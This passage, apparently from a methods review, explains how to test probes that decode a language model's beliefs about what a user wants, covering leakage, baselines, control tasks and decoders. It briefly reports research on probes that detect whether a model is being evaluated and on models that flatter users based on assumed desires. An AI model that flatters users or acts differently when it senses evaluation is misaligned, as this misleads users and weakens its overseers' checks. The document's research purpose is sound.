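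The bag-of-words classifier scored 0.48, but it had only fourteen different opening clauses to learn from at a time, whereas the language model had already been trained on a large amount of human writing. A word counter trained on thousands of ways to ask for criticism would probably do much better. A fairer comparison would include *sentence embeddings*, which are vectors from a smaller model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. *Structured but Silent* (2026) included them when testing probes for the capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for word counts, n-grams and embeddings. On Kwon's stated intents, an embedding classifier might well come close to the probe. That would mean recognising paraphrases is enough for the task, though it wouldn't make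 the probe wrong about the senders.

Matching the wording of messages does not work for some desires. As Kwon points out, it is hard to ask to vent without using the usual words for venting, which is why the bag-of-words classifier reached 0.79 on that contrast.

Matching also can't make the labels true of real people, because Kwon fixed them by construction. A real person making a birthday present for their mother might be desperate to hear about flaws while there is still time to fix them, and someone putting a birdhouse in a portfolio might hope to hear that it looks great. If many people are like this, a probe can score 0.95 on the implied intents because it reproduces Kwon's assumptions about presents and portfolios.

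A researcher could combine matched endings with real labels. Participants would chat with the assistant about something they had made, then all send the same closing sentence, supplied by the researcher, so that the text at the probe's position is identical. Before seeing the reply, each participant would report which kind of reply they wanted. The researcher couldn't hold out phrasings as Kwon did, because participants would choose their own wording in the earlier conversation, but could run the wording baseline on that conversation to measure how much their vocabulary revealed about what they wanted.

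### Changing one feature of the style

Another approach is to keep the desire the same and edit the style. *What gives you away* did this for user attributes, using probes modelled on those of Chen and colleagues. Its author took 48 neutral messages on topics like cooking and travel and changed one feature at a time, which gave 520 pairs. The edits included adding an emoji, removing punctuation, switching to British spelling and expanding contractions. The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B.

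Adding one emoji shifted the gender probe's output by an average of 0.62 *logits* (the value of $w \cdot h + b$ before conversion to a probability), compared with 0.035 for random edits. It changed the probe's prediction in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. An emoji in the middle of the message kept 89% of the effect across the gender and status conditions tested, so most of the effect did not depend on the emoji being close to the position where the probe reads. British spelling and expanded contractions had almost no effect. Probes retrained on three other models showed similar sensitivities, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, although the emoji's effect on gender was less than half as large in two of those models.

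Counting changed answers can be misleading when a probe has a strong default. This one gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of being from a man, which is 2.75 logits. "As a dad of three" raised that to 5.5 logits, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to about zero. The two phrases moved the probe equally far, but neither turned the reading clearly female. A researcher should therefore report the shift in logits as well as the number of changed answers. (One reader asked whether the male default belonged to the probe or to the model, and the author's follow-up tests didn't settle it.)

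The same test would work for desires. The researcher takes messages from people whose wants are on record and adds an exclamation mark, or puts everything in lower case. The edit can't change what the sender wanted, but a shift in the probe's output isn't always an error, because style can be evidence of desire. If people who want praise use more exclamation marks, a good probe's output should shift a little towards "praise" when one is added.

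How much is a little? In the earlier example with invented numbers, 40% of real people who wanted praise used exclamation marks, as did 30% of those who wanted criticism. If nothing else in the message bears on the matter, adding one should move the estimate by the logarithm of the odds ratio:

$$\ln \frac{0.4 / 0.6}{0.3 / 0.7} \approx 0.44$$

Among the personas, the rates were 80% and 10%, which gives $\ln 36 \approx 3.58$. If a probe had learned the personas' habits, a real person's exclamation mark would shift its output about eight times too much. The single-edit test is therefore much more informative once a researcher has self-reports from enough people to estimate how often each habit goes with each desire.

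### Crossing desire with framing

Single edits show what a probe is sensitive to, but not whether the effect of style can outweigh the effect of the desire. To test this, a researcher needs messages that combine every style with every desire.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) ran such a test on probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated or is helping an ordinary user. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and casual chat, so a prompt's purpose and format always change together. Devbunova added the missing combinations, including ordinary user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark-style questions. A probe trained in the usual way classified 94.5% of these requests as evaluations and missed all the casual prompts that stood in for evaluations. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without changing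 their structure, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout.

A probe trained on all four combinations misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This is encouraging, but the improved probe may partly have learned to recognise where the prompts came from. Each combination had its own source or rewriting process, and the casual evaluation prompts were a rough substitute taken from a dialogue dataset.

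For desires, the two factors could be what the sender wants and whether the message sounds warm or flat. Here are invented results for two probes, each tested on 100 messages per combination. The numbers are the messages for which the probe's output was "praise":

| | Warm message | Flat message |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe A:** sender wants praise | 88 | 81 |
| **Probe A:** sender wants criticism | 17 | 12 |
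| **Probe B:** sender wants praise | 94 | 21 |
| **Probe B:** sender wants criticism | 83 | 6 |

Probe A passes. Averaged over the two framings, changing the desire changes its output in 70 of 100 messages, and changing the framing changes it in 6. Probe B's output changes in 13 messages when the desire changes and in 75 when the framing changes, so it mainly detects warmth and is only slightly sensitive to desire.

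An ordinary test set could easily fail to show this. Suppose the two desires are equally common, 90% of people who want praise write warmly, and 90% of people who want criticism write flatly. Probe A would then be right 87.4% of the time and probe B 86.5%. When the four groups in the table are the same size, the probes' accuracies are 85% and 56.5%. Probe B's errors are concentrated among people who want criticism but write warmly and people who want praise but write flatly. If the writer belongs to either group, probe B would be wrong about her most of the time.

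Such people are uncommon in this example, so a researcher has to look for them. The best source is a large set of real messages with blind self-reports, where raters judge the framing without seeing the self-reports. If too few turn up, the researcher can have messages rewritten in the other framing and ask the senders whether the new version still expresses what they wanted. Rewriting can introduce artifacts, however. In Devbunova, the rewriting model added stray answers to some requests. Before Devbunova removed these, the usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations, which made the probe look better than it was.

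The researcher can also train the probe on all four groups, as Devbunova did, which should reduce its reliance on warmth. But a good score on those groups is then weaker evidence, so the probe also needs to be tested on a framing that was not in the training data, such as sarcasm or a very formal letter.

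## Keeping the probe from learning its own test

Even with well-controlled wording, a probe can score well without having learned anything about desire. It may have memorised people who also appear in the test data, or the researcher may have tried so many versions of the probe that one did well by luck. A probe *overfits* when it learns features of one dataset that don't carry over to new people. *Leakage* hides overfitting by letting information about the test labels reach the probe through a flaw in the data split or the scoring.

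### How a probe can score well on meaningless labels

If each activation has $d$ entries, a linear probe can divide up to $d + 1$ messages into any two groups, unless the activations line up in a special way. Suppose a researcher collects one message from each of 200 people, saves activations with 2,000 entries, and labels each person "praise" or "criticism" by tossing a coin. Some set of weights will reproduce all 200 tosses, giving the probe 100% training accuracy, but on new people it will be right about half the time.

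Testing on new people exposes this kind of memorising, but it doesn't help if the researcher uses the same test to choose among many probes. Suppose the researcher trains a probe at each of 40 layers and tests them all on the same 50 new people, whose labels are also coin tosses. Each probe gets about 25 right, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If the layers' results were independent, there would be a 73% chance that at least one probe got 32 or more right, and the best of the 40 would average about 65% accuracy. With 500 test people, the best would average about 55%.

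Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so in practice a good result by chance is less likely than this suggests. But researchers usually try several penalties and token positions as well as several layers, which makes a chance result more likely.

Published estimates of the inflation vary. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's output only because of this choice. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found almost no inflation in two language models, but it compared against a setting fixed in advance, not with the best setting on the test data. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), the inflation grows with the number of settings searched and is worst for samples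 in the low hundreds. A survey-based desire study would probably be about that size.

### Choosing the layer inside the training data

The remedy is *nested cross-validation*, which chooses the layer and settings without using the people who provide the score. With 200 people, it could work like this:

1. Divide the people into five groups of 40 and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 160 into four groups. For every combination of layer and penalty, train on three groups and score on the fourth, until each group has been the fourth once.
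3. Take the combination with the best average, retrain it on all 160 people, and score it once on the 40 set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the five groups set aside in turn, and average the five scores.

With 40 layers and five penalties, this requires training about 4,000 small probes, which is feasible because the language model processes each message only once. Any other step that learns from the data, such as rescaling or compressing the activations, must also use only the training groups.

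The five rounds may choose different layers. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the selection over 50 splits and chose layer 30 most often, but only 16 times, followed by layer 29 with 13. The final score therefore measures how well the whole procedure works and is poor evidence that any particular layer is special.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

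To find out what score luck alone could produce, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the people, repeat the whole procedure, and record the best score. After $K$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels}}{K + 1}$$

Kwon used shuffled labels to set the chance level for the probe of recognition and evaluation. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.56 to 0.61, depending on the layer, so a score of 0.60 with the real labels would have been weak evidence, even though guessing gives 0.50. With the real labels, the probe scored clearly higher at every layer.

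With 100 shuffles of the labels, $p$ can't fall below about 0.01, and correcting for a search over 21 layers can raise that minimum to 0.21. Recording the best layer's score in every shuffle accounts for the search, so no further correction is needed. If each person has one label for several messages, the researcher should shuffle labels between people and keep each person's messages together.

Shuffling tests whether the labels have any relation to the activations, which is a low bar. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, applied a harder test to a probe trained on cases where a text contradicts what a language model already knows. The probe had to separate 108 claims in which the model had restored a biography's true year from 62 in which it had copied a false one. At the last layer its AUC was 0.98. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random member of one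 class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.)

That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because untrained probes can also score well. Yen drew probe weights at random, and 95% of these random directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91 at the same layer. After correction for 21 layers, the trained probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them. When two small sets of messages differ in many respects at once, many directions will separate them. A set of 60 messages from people who want praise and 60 from people who want criticism could easily have the same problem.

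### Control tasks, smaller probes and code length

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

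| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the 1,000-unit probe is much better at memorising. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the activations.

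Shrinking the hidden layer is a form of *regularisation*, which means restricting a probe so it can't fit every detail of its training data. A penalty on large weights and a smaller training set could also improve selectivity, though not at every setting. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the probe during training) and stopping training early didn't help reliably. Kwon regularised by compressing each activation to at most 40 numbers before training.

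In a desire study, the researcher assigns random labels by person instead of by word, giving each participant one random want that applies to all her messages. If the data are split by message, accuracy on these labels shows how far the probe can get just by recognising who is writing. Accuracy should be at chance if the data are split by person, because nothing connects a new person to her random label. A higher score would be a sign of leakage.

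A second control suits people whose wants change. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. The equivalent here would be to shuffle each person's labels among her own messages. If a probe clearly beats this control, it can distinguish the evening when the writer hoped for praise from the evenings when she wanted criticism. Otherwise, it may have learned only that she usually wants criticism.

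*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. In the paper, a method that looked selective by other tests still scored 74% on random parts of speech. Activations may contribute to such success by already making each word, or each person, easy to identify.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort behind a score instead. They ask how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label predicted at 0.8 costs 0.32 bits, a guess at 0.5 costs 1, and a confident mistake at 0.1 costs 3.3. In the simpler of their two methods, the probe learns as it goes:

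$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} C_j$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, and the data come in $S$ blocks. The $n_1$ labels in the first block take $\log_2 K$ bits each to encode because there is no trained probe yet. $C_j$ is the number of bits needed to encode the labels in block $j$ using the predictions of a probe trained on all the earlier blocks. With 200 people and two wants, the first block might contain ten labels, which take one bit each. A probe trained on those ten predicts the next ten, a probe trained on 20 predicts the next 20, and so on. Labels assigned by coin toss would take at least 200 bits on average. If the real labels take 120, the probe has found a pattern that it could learn from few people.

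Code length can reveal memorisation that accuracy misses. At the lowest layer of ELMo, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random part-of-speech labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Across ten probe settings at that layer, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion in eight and code length in none. A short code does not rule out leakage, however, so each block of data must contain different people.

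### What has to stay together in a split

Suppose 100 people send five messages each, every person has one standing preference, and the researcher puts a random 80% of the messages in the training set. More than 99% of the test messages will come from someone who also has messages in the training set. If one person always signs off with her initials, the probe can learn that those initials go with "criticism" and label her test message correctly without learning anything that applies to other people.

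Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tried both kinds of split on probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The dataset had several questions about each scientist. When each scientist's questions were kept together, one probe on Llama had an AUC of 0.73 or 0.77, depending on the evaluation procedure. When questions were split at random, its AUC was 0.90. A different detector, based mainly on how the answer changes when words are deleted, gained only about 0.01 from the random split. The scientists were the subjects of the questions, not the people who wrote them, but a probe could pick up an author's habits in the same way.

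*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) found that a leaking train-test split raised accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points, depending on which classifier was trained on the item descriptions. Because the gain varies so much by method, nobody can correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

Leakage can also lower a score. The two messages in a matched pair are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe tends to give both the same label and gets the test message wrong. Yen's probe scored 0.244 at one layer when a random split separated pairs, and 0.56 when they stayed together. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026), a study of predicting the next move in a dialogue, found leakage effects in both directions. These partly cancelled out in the total, so an unchanged total doesn't prove that a split is free of leakage.

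A desire study should therefore keep these together:

- All messages from one person. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) did this for real ChatGPT conversations by grouping them by scrambled internet address and country. That is only approximate, since a household can share an address and one person can use several.
- All messages built on one phrasing. *KinyaMed* (2026) warns that a search for exact duplicates misses phrases inside longer phrases, such as "be blunt" inside "please be blunt with me".
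- Both members of a matched pair, along with any paraphrases or restyled copies of either.

When the same phrasings recur across people, the cleanest test uses messages in which both the person and the phrasing are new to the probe. This means leaving out messages where only one is new, and a small study has few messages to spare.

### A preference probe that fell from 84.5% to 61.5%

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of such errors in Kirin's own work. Kirin tested whether the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times per token, show which of two replies a person preferred. The reply pairs came from HH-RLHF, so the labels are paid raters' choices, not users' desires.

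Version 1 reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe and 95.2% for an *evaluator*, a larger network that compares the two replies. Version 3, from November 2026, reported 61.5% and 64.7%.

The evaluator had learned to prefer whichever reply came first. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. In a rerun of that test, the evaluator was 94.9% accurate, but swapping the replies cut its accuracy to 19.2%. In 75.8% of pairs, it picked the first reply in both orders.

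To see how this works, let $s(c, r)$ be the score with the preferred reply $c$ first and the rejected reply $r$ second, where a positive score picks the first reply. It splits into two parts:

$$s(c,r) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}[s(c,r) - s(r,c)]}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}[s(c,r) + s(r,c)]}_{\text{order}}$$

The order part averaged +1.26. If the content part for some pair is −0.5, the evaluator leans towards the wrong reply. But with the preferred reply first, the total is still about +0.76, so the pair counts as correct. Version 1 included an order check, which found a correlation of −0.94 between scores in the two orders. This check couldn't detect the bias because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. An effective check scores every pair in both orders and uses only the content part.

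The linear probe's training data included its test answers. For each pair of replies, Kirin had made one row by subtracting the rejected reply's activations from the preferred reply's, and a second row by reversing all the signs and the label. A random split by row put one row in the training set and the other in the test set for many pairs. A linear probe with no constant term that classifies one of these rows correctly will always classify the other correctly too.

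Another probe, which judged one reply at a time, scored 21.75%, well below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set with the opposite label. Version 1 took the contrast between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. Once Kirin split the data by pair, the single-reply probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly and ranked pairs almost as well as the other probe, so the contrast no longer supported that claim. Counting the pairs that appear in both the training and test sets would catch this problem, and the count should be zero.

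Version 2 fixed the split but introduced a fault that made the probe look worse. The software kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, which cut off the final reply in long conversations. Since the two texts in a pair differ only in that reply, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs had identical inputs, including 34 whose full texts were already the same. The scoring counted all 649 as errors. The reported accuracy was 56.5%, but on the 7,351 pairs that still differed it was 61.5%. Counting identical inputs would reveal this fault, and keeping the end of each text and giving half credit for ties would fix it.

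The corrected result is weak but probably real. Picking the longer reply is right 51.8% of the time, and a classifier using length and the overall size of the activations reaches 52.9%, about nine points below the probe. Kirin didn't run a wording baseline, so vocabulary could explain some of that lead. Because the data was split by pair, the same rater's pairs may also be in both the training and test sets.

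### People and settings the probe hasn't met

Even when the data are split by person, the training and test participants come from the same study, where they probably used the same interface and wrote about similar things. Probes often do worse when the whole setting changes.

The closest evidence concerns another property of real writers. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to judge language learners' proficiency from their essays, using nine collections in seven languages. On a random split, the probes' average agreement with the official levels was 0.587, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average fell to 0.379 when they tested on a collection left out of training. The probes' lead over a baseline that used only text, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Leaving out a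 whole collection is a demanding test, because for five of the nine it also removed the language from the training data.

Ordinary tests may not show which probes will still work after such a change. For *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, two designs both scored 0.63 on data like their training data, again with 0 as chance. On a dataset left out of training, one scored 0.46 and the other 0.17. Under larger changes, the better design scored 0.26 to 0.35. The probability the model gave to its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57 throughout.

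Not every probe fails like this. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for a model's mix-ups about information in its prompt. The probe still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of distracting material was new. But each test changed only one of these, whereas a new group of people will differ in several ways at once.

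### A final test set used once

Nested selection gives a fair estimate for people like those in the study. To make a claim about people in general, the researcher also needs a final test set that played no part in building the probe. *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (2026) divided 5,000 Amazon reviewers into 3,000 for training, two groups of 500 for adjustments, and 1,000 for the test. The researchers fixed their features, measures and main analyses before opening the test data, and scored the test group only once.

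For a desire probe, the final set should contain only people who appear nowhere else in the data, preferably recruited later or through another service. They should differ from the development sample in a way that matters for the claim. If the writer might send her story after an hour of chat, for example, the final set needs long conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs to detect cyberattack requests failed on long ones. They also set their decision thresholds on different kinds of data from the final test, so that the thresholds couldn't be tuned to it.

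Before opening the final set, the researcher should write down the layer, the penalty, the threshold, the rule for ground truth, the baselines and what will count as success. Kirin did something similar for a later comparison of two small networks, deciding beforehand that a lead would count only if its whole 95% interval was above zero. The lead was 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, and Kirin reported it as unresolved. But Kirin had already used the same 8,000 test pairs for the linear probes, so the test set was no longer fresh.

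If the probe fails, the researcher can study its mistakes and improve it, but the test participants' data then becomes development data, and the improved probe must be tested on new people. Since each attempt uses up participants who are expensive to recruit, the final test should wait until the probe has passed the cheaper checks.

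## Telling the probe's errors from the model's errors

If a probe passes all these checks and then agrees with 66% of new people's blind self-reports, the disagreements can have two causes. The probe may decode the model's estimate of a person's desires incorrectly, or it may decode the estimate correctly when the estimate itself is wrong. Retraining the probe can fix only the first kind of error.

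Let $p$ be the share of people for whom the probe's output matches the model's belief, and let $q$ be the share for whom the model's belief matches what the person wants. If there are only two possible wants, the probe can agree with the person in two ways. Both steps can be right, or both can be wrong and cancel out. For example, the model might take the writer to want criticism when she wants praise, and the probe might misread the model's belief as "praise". If the two kinds of error are independent,

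$$\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, this gives $0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66$. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.9$, it also gives 0.66, because swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change the formula. Here are the two cases for 100 people:

| | $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.7$ | $p = 0.7$, $q = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the model correctly, model is right about the person | 63 | 63 |
| Probe reads the model correctly, model is wrong about the person | 27 | 7 |
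| Probe misreads the model, model is right about the person | 7 | 27 |
| Both are wrong, so the probe is right by accident | 3 | 3 |

A perfect reading of the model would raise agreement to only 70% in the left-hand case but to 90% in the right-hand one. A researcher can't tell from the 66% score which case applies.

Real errors may not be independent, since a vague message could cause errors in both the model and the probe. Depending on how much the errors overlap, agreement in either case could be from 60% to 80%. So it is risky to estimate $q$ and solve the formula for $p$. It is better to record what the model believes about each person, separately from both the probe and the person's answer, and count the matches.

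### Inferring the model's belief from its answers

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, published by the research lab Transluce, developed a way to get such a record. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, a model may give the rate for the euro. It never says that it takes the user to be French, but its answer depends on some such assumption. The researchers look for these assumptions systematically:

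1. They add a follow-up question to the conversation. The answer should depend on the trait of interest without the question naming it, as with "Where can I renew my driver's license?" for nationality.
2. The model answers the question several times.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, acts as a judge. For each answer, it picks which value of the trait the assistant seems to have assumed, or "none of the above". The researchers repeat this with the options in different orders.
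4. They average the judge's probabilities over all the answers and orders. The most probable value is the model's revealed belief.

They used this procedure to build SynthSys, a training set covering 80 traits, such as how often someone exercises. For each value of a trait, a language model wrote hidden instructions that reveal it ("The user is a mother of 2 children") and user questions whose answers should depend on it. They kept an example only if the revealed belief matched the intended value and the instructions had made that value more probable. Without the second condition, a model that assumes every user is American would seem to have learned an American user's nationality from the instructions. About 20% of the examples passed for Llama-3.1-8B and 26% for Llama-3.1-70B.

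The researchers then trained a *decoder*, which does the job of a probe but answers questions in words. It starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives the activations from the user's message, but not the text, along with a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" It never receives the activations from the hidden instructions, where it could look up the answer.

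A test on real people used conversations from PRISM, whose participants had reported their gender in a survey. The decoder for Llama-3.1-8B matched self-reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. We would expect this pattern if the decoder mostly recovers the model's beliefs and the model is often wrong about people.

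If we treat gender as a two-way label and assume independent errors, the formula gives $q \approx 0.74$ for the model's accuracy. Without independence, the same two scores allow any value from 0.34 to 0.88. Choi and colleagues had both records, so they could have counted how often the revealed belief matched the self-report, but their write-up doesn't include that number.

### What the PRISM result leaves out

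The 73% covers only conversations in which the model's answers were consistent. The researchers followed up by requesting a Wikipedia-style information box about the user and, separately, the user's obituary, and kept a conversation only if both gave the same gender, whether or not it was correct. This makes the labels cleaner, but it leaves out users for whom the model gave inconsistent answers, and a probe may do worse on them.

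Finding usable follow-up requests was also hard. When the researchers asked for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. Every prompt they tried for the other PRISM traits (age, region, employment and marital status) was also heavily biased, as was every prompt for gender in the 70B model, so they used the survey answers instead. On real conversations, they therefore compared the decoder with revealed belief only for gender, and in only one model.

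Choi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the PRISM participants' self-reported gender, and these predicted the model's revealed belief less well than the decoder did. They point out that researchers commonly train probes on true labels to find out what a model believes. A probe trained that way can pick up any sign of gender in the activations, including signs that the model doesn't use. However, some of the decoder's lead may come from having more information, because it received the whole of the last user message, while the linear probes received only five token positions at one layer.

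For desires, the follow-up request has to reveal what the model infers the writer wants. One candidate is "Write the diary entry I'd write tonight if your reply was exactly what I wanted." The researcher should try it first on messages that give no hint of a desire and messages that state one outright. If every entry describes the writer's delight at compliments, the request has the same flaw as the third-person story.

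### A decoder may be doing its own guessing

A decoder that is itself a language model can answer from the text and its own knowledge instead of the activations, which a linear probe can't do. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested decoders of this general type on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder averaged 64%, the same as an ordinary copy of the model given only the text.

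They then trained a model on the biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods and home countries. The decoder, which hadn't learned these facts, got none of them right from the model's activations. In the reverse test, only the decoder had learned the facts, and it gave the correct answers 12% to 45% of the time from the activations of a model that hadn't. Lucky guesses may account for some of that, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers. Still, the decoder seems to have been drawing on its own training.

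Choi and colleagues' decoder began as a copy of the model it reads, so the two probably share most of their stereotypes, and the decoder could match the revealed belief just by making the same guess about the user. A useful control would train the same decoder on the text alone. If it still matched revealed belief 73% of the time, the activations would have added nothing.

### Asking the model directly

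Is all this necessary, when a researcher could just ask the model what the writer wants? Direct questions did well on several of Choi and colleagues' tests, but worse on gender, which models may be reluctant to discuss. With Llama-3.1-70B, direct questions matched PRISM participants' self-reported gender only 26% of the time in free-form answers and 6% in multiple choice. Scores that far below a coin toss suggest that the model was avoiding the question. (The decoder managed 47%, which is also no better than a coin toss.)

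Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer more encouraging evidence from questions about the world. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and asked for 16 judgements or decisions per case. They fitted a single number per case, the model's degree of belief, and tested how well it predicted answers they had held back. For the best models, asking once for the probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance. Asking weak models recovered much less, and their decisions also shifted when the same choice was framed as a bet.

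Asking a strong model directly what someone hopes to hear about a short story may work fairly well, because the topic isn't sensitive like gender. But researchers often run probes on small open models, where a single question is least reliable, so several questions with different wordings are safer. Holmov and colleagues did something similar for Belief Self-Distillation by averaging multiple-choice answers, although all their questions asked about the user directly.

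The researcher should read the probe and ask the model the question at the same point in the conversation. If a model thinks before it replies, its belief at the end of the writer's message may differ from its belief after a page of reasoning. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models gave for that case depended on which line of reasoning had come before. The researcher should also ask the question in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking it can change the reply.

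Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, found that having models state their assumptions about a user before answering could make the answers more flattering. Their study is the closest to the writer's case, because the assumptions included whether the user was seeking validation, emotional support or information. They trained linear probes to predict these stated assumptions from the activations of two Llama models.

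Many of these probes predicted one model's assumptions from another model's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes worked best with labels from the larger Llama-3.3-70B, and the smaller model's own statements were too poor to use as labels. Evidently, a probe can use the small model's activations to predict how a larger model would label the same text, so decoding a label from those activations doesn't show that the small model believes it.

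Cheng and colleagues also have evidence that models misjudge what people want. When crowdworkers read messages that implicitly sought validation as if they were written to another person, 94% said the sender was seeking reassurance or empathy rather than information. When a separate group imagined sending the same messages to an AI, only 58% expected reassurance or empathy. The models' scores for validation-seeking averaged above 0.72 out of 1, and the models also overestimated the need for comfort in a comparison based on which kind of support they rated higher.

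If that is right, a probe could read these models perfectly and still output "praise" for too many people. But the study doesn't measure $q$. The crowdworkers hadn't written the messages, the two groups answered differently worded questions, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that what people expect may not be what they prefer.

### Should a probe match the model or the person?

Researchers who build these tools often argue that only the model's belief matters. Choi and colleagues say the extracted representation should match the model's beliefs "rather than reality". Holmov and colleagues go further and write that a model's belief about its user "has no external ground truth".

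For many purposes this is the right standard. Suppose an assistant keeps flattering a writer, and its developers suspect that it takes her to be fragile. They need to know what the model assumes about her, even if the assumption is wrong. If the model thinks she wants praise when she actually wants criticism, a probe that outputs "criticism" is right about her but fails as a monitor of the model, because it hides the cause of the flattery.

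But someone who uses the output to learn about the writer, such as a company counting how many of its users want criticism or an assistant choosing its next reply, needs the output to be right about her. If she gets the wrong reply because the model was mistaken about what she wanted, it doesn't help her that the probe accurately reported the model's belief.

Holmov and colleagues' phrase conflates whether the probe reads the model's belief correctly with whether that belief is true. Surveying users can't establish what the model believes, so there is indeed no ground truth outside the model for the probe's reading. But the belief is about a person's desires, so whether it is true depends on what she actually wants. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the general point that a belief is correct only if it is true, so a false belief is defective as a belief.

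Philosophers disagree about whether a representation must be able to misrepresent, as Harding requires. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces this requirement to the idea that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. It drops the requirement, arguing that neither explains anything by itself. This may well be right as a theory of representation, but a reader of the probe's output still has a practical reason to separate true beliefs from false ones.

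The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built needs both standards because it let users both see and change the model's picture of them. A user can notice that the model's picture of her is wrong only if the display matches the model, and she can correct it only if she is the authority on what is true. A study can respect both positions by reporting $p$ and $q$ separately, along with the probe's agreement with the person. If the study claims that the probe reads what users want, that agreement must be its headline score.

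### Changing the activations and watching the behaviour

So far the evidence about the model has been correlational. To find out whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations while leaving the text alone. The simplest version, *steering*, adds a direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ might be the probe's weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If pushing towards "praise" makes the replies warmer, and pushing along random directions of the same length doesn't, then that direction can affect the model's behaviour. Alternatively, researchers can remove part of the activations and see what stops working.

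Removal tests show that an accurate probe may rely partly on information the model does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into separate features and studied a published probe for whether statements are true. Removing features that both the probe and the model used flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal-sized set that only the probe used flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's reading.

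Choi and colleagues found a similar split between two versions of their decoder. One read a single middle layer and the other read all layers, and neither was clearly better at reading the activations. They then adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a different answer, for instance "male" instead of "female". The model's behaviour usually changed to match when they used the all-layer decoder, but changed much less when they used the single-layer one.

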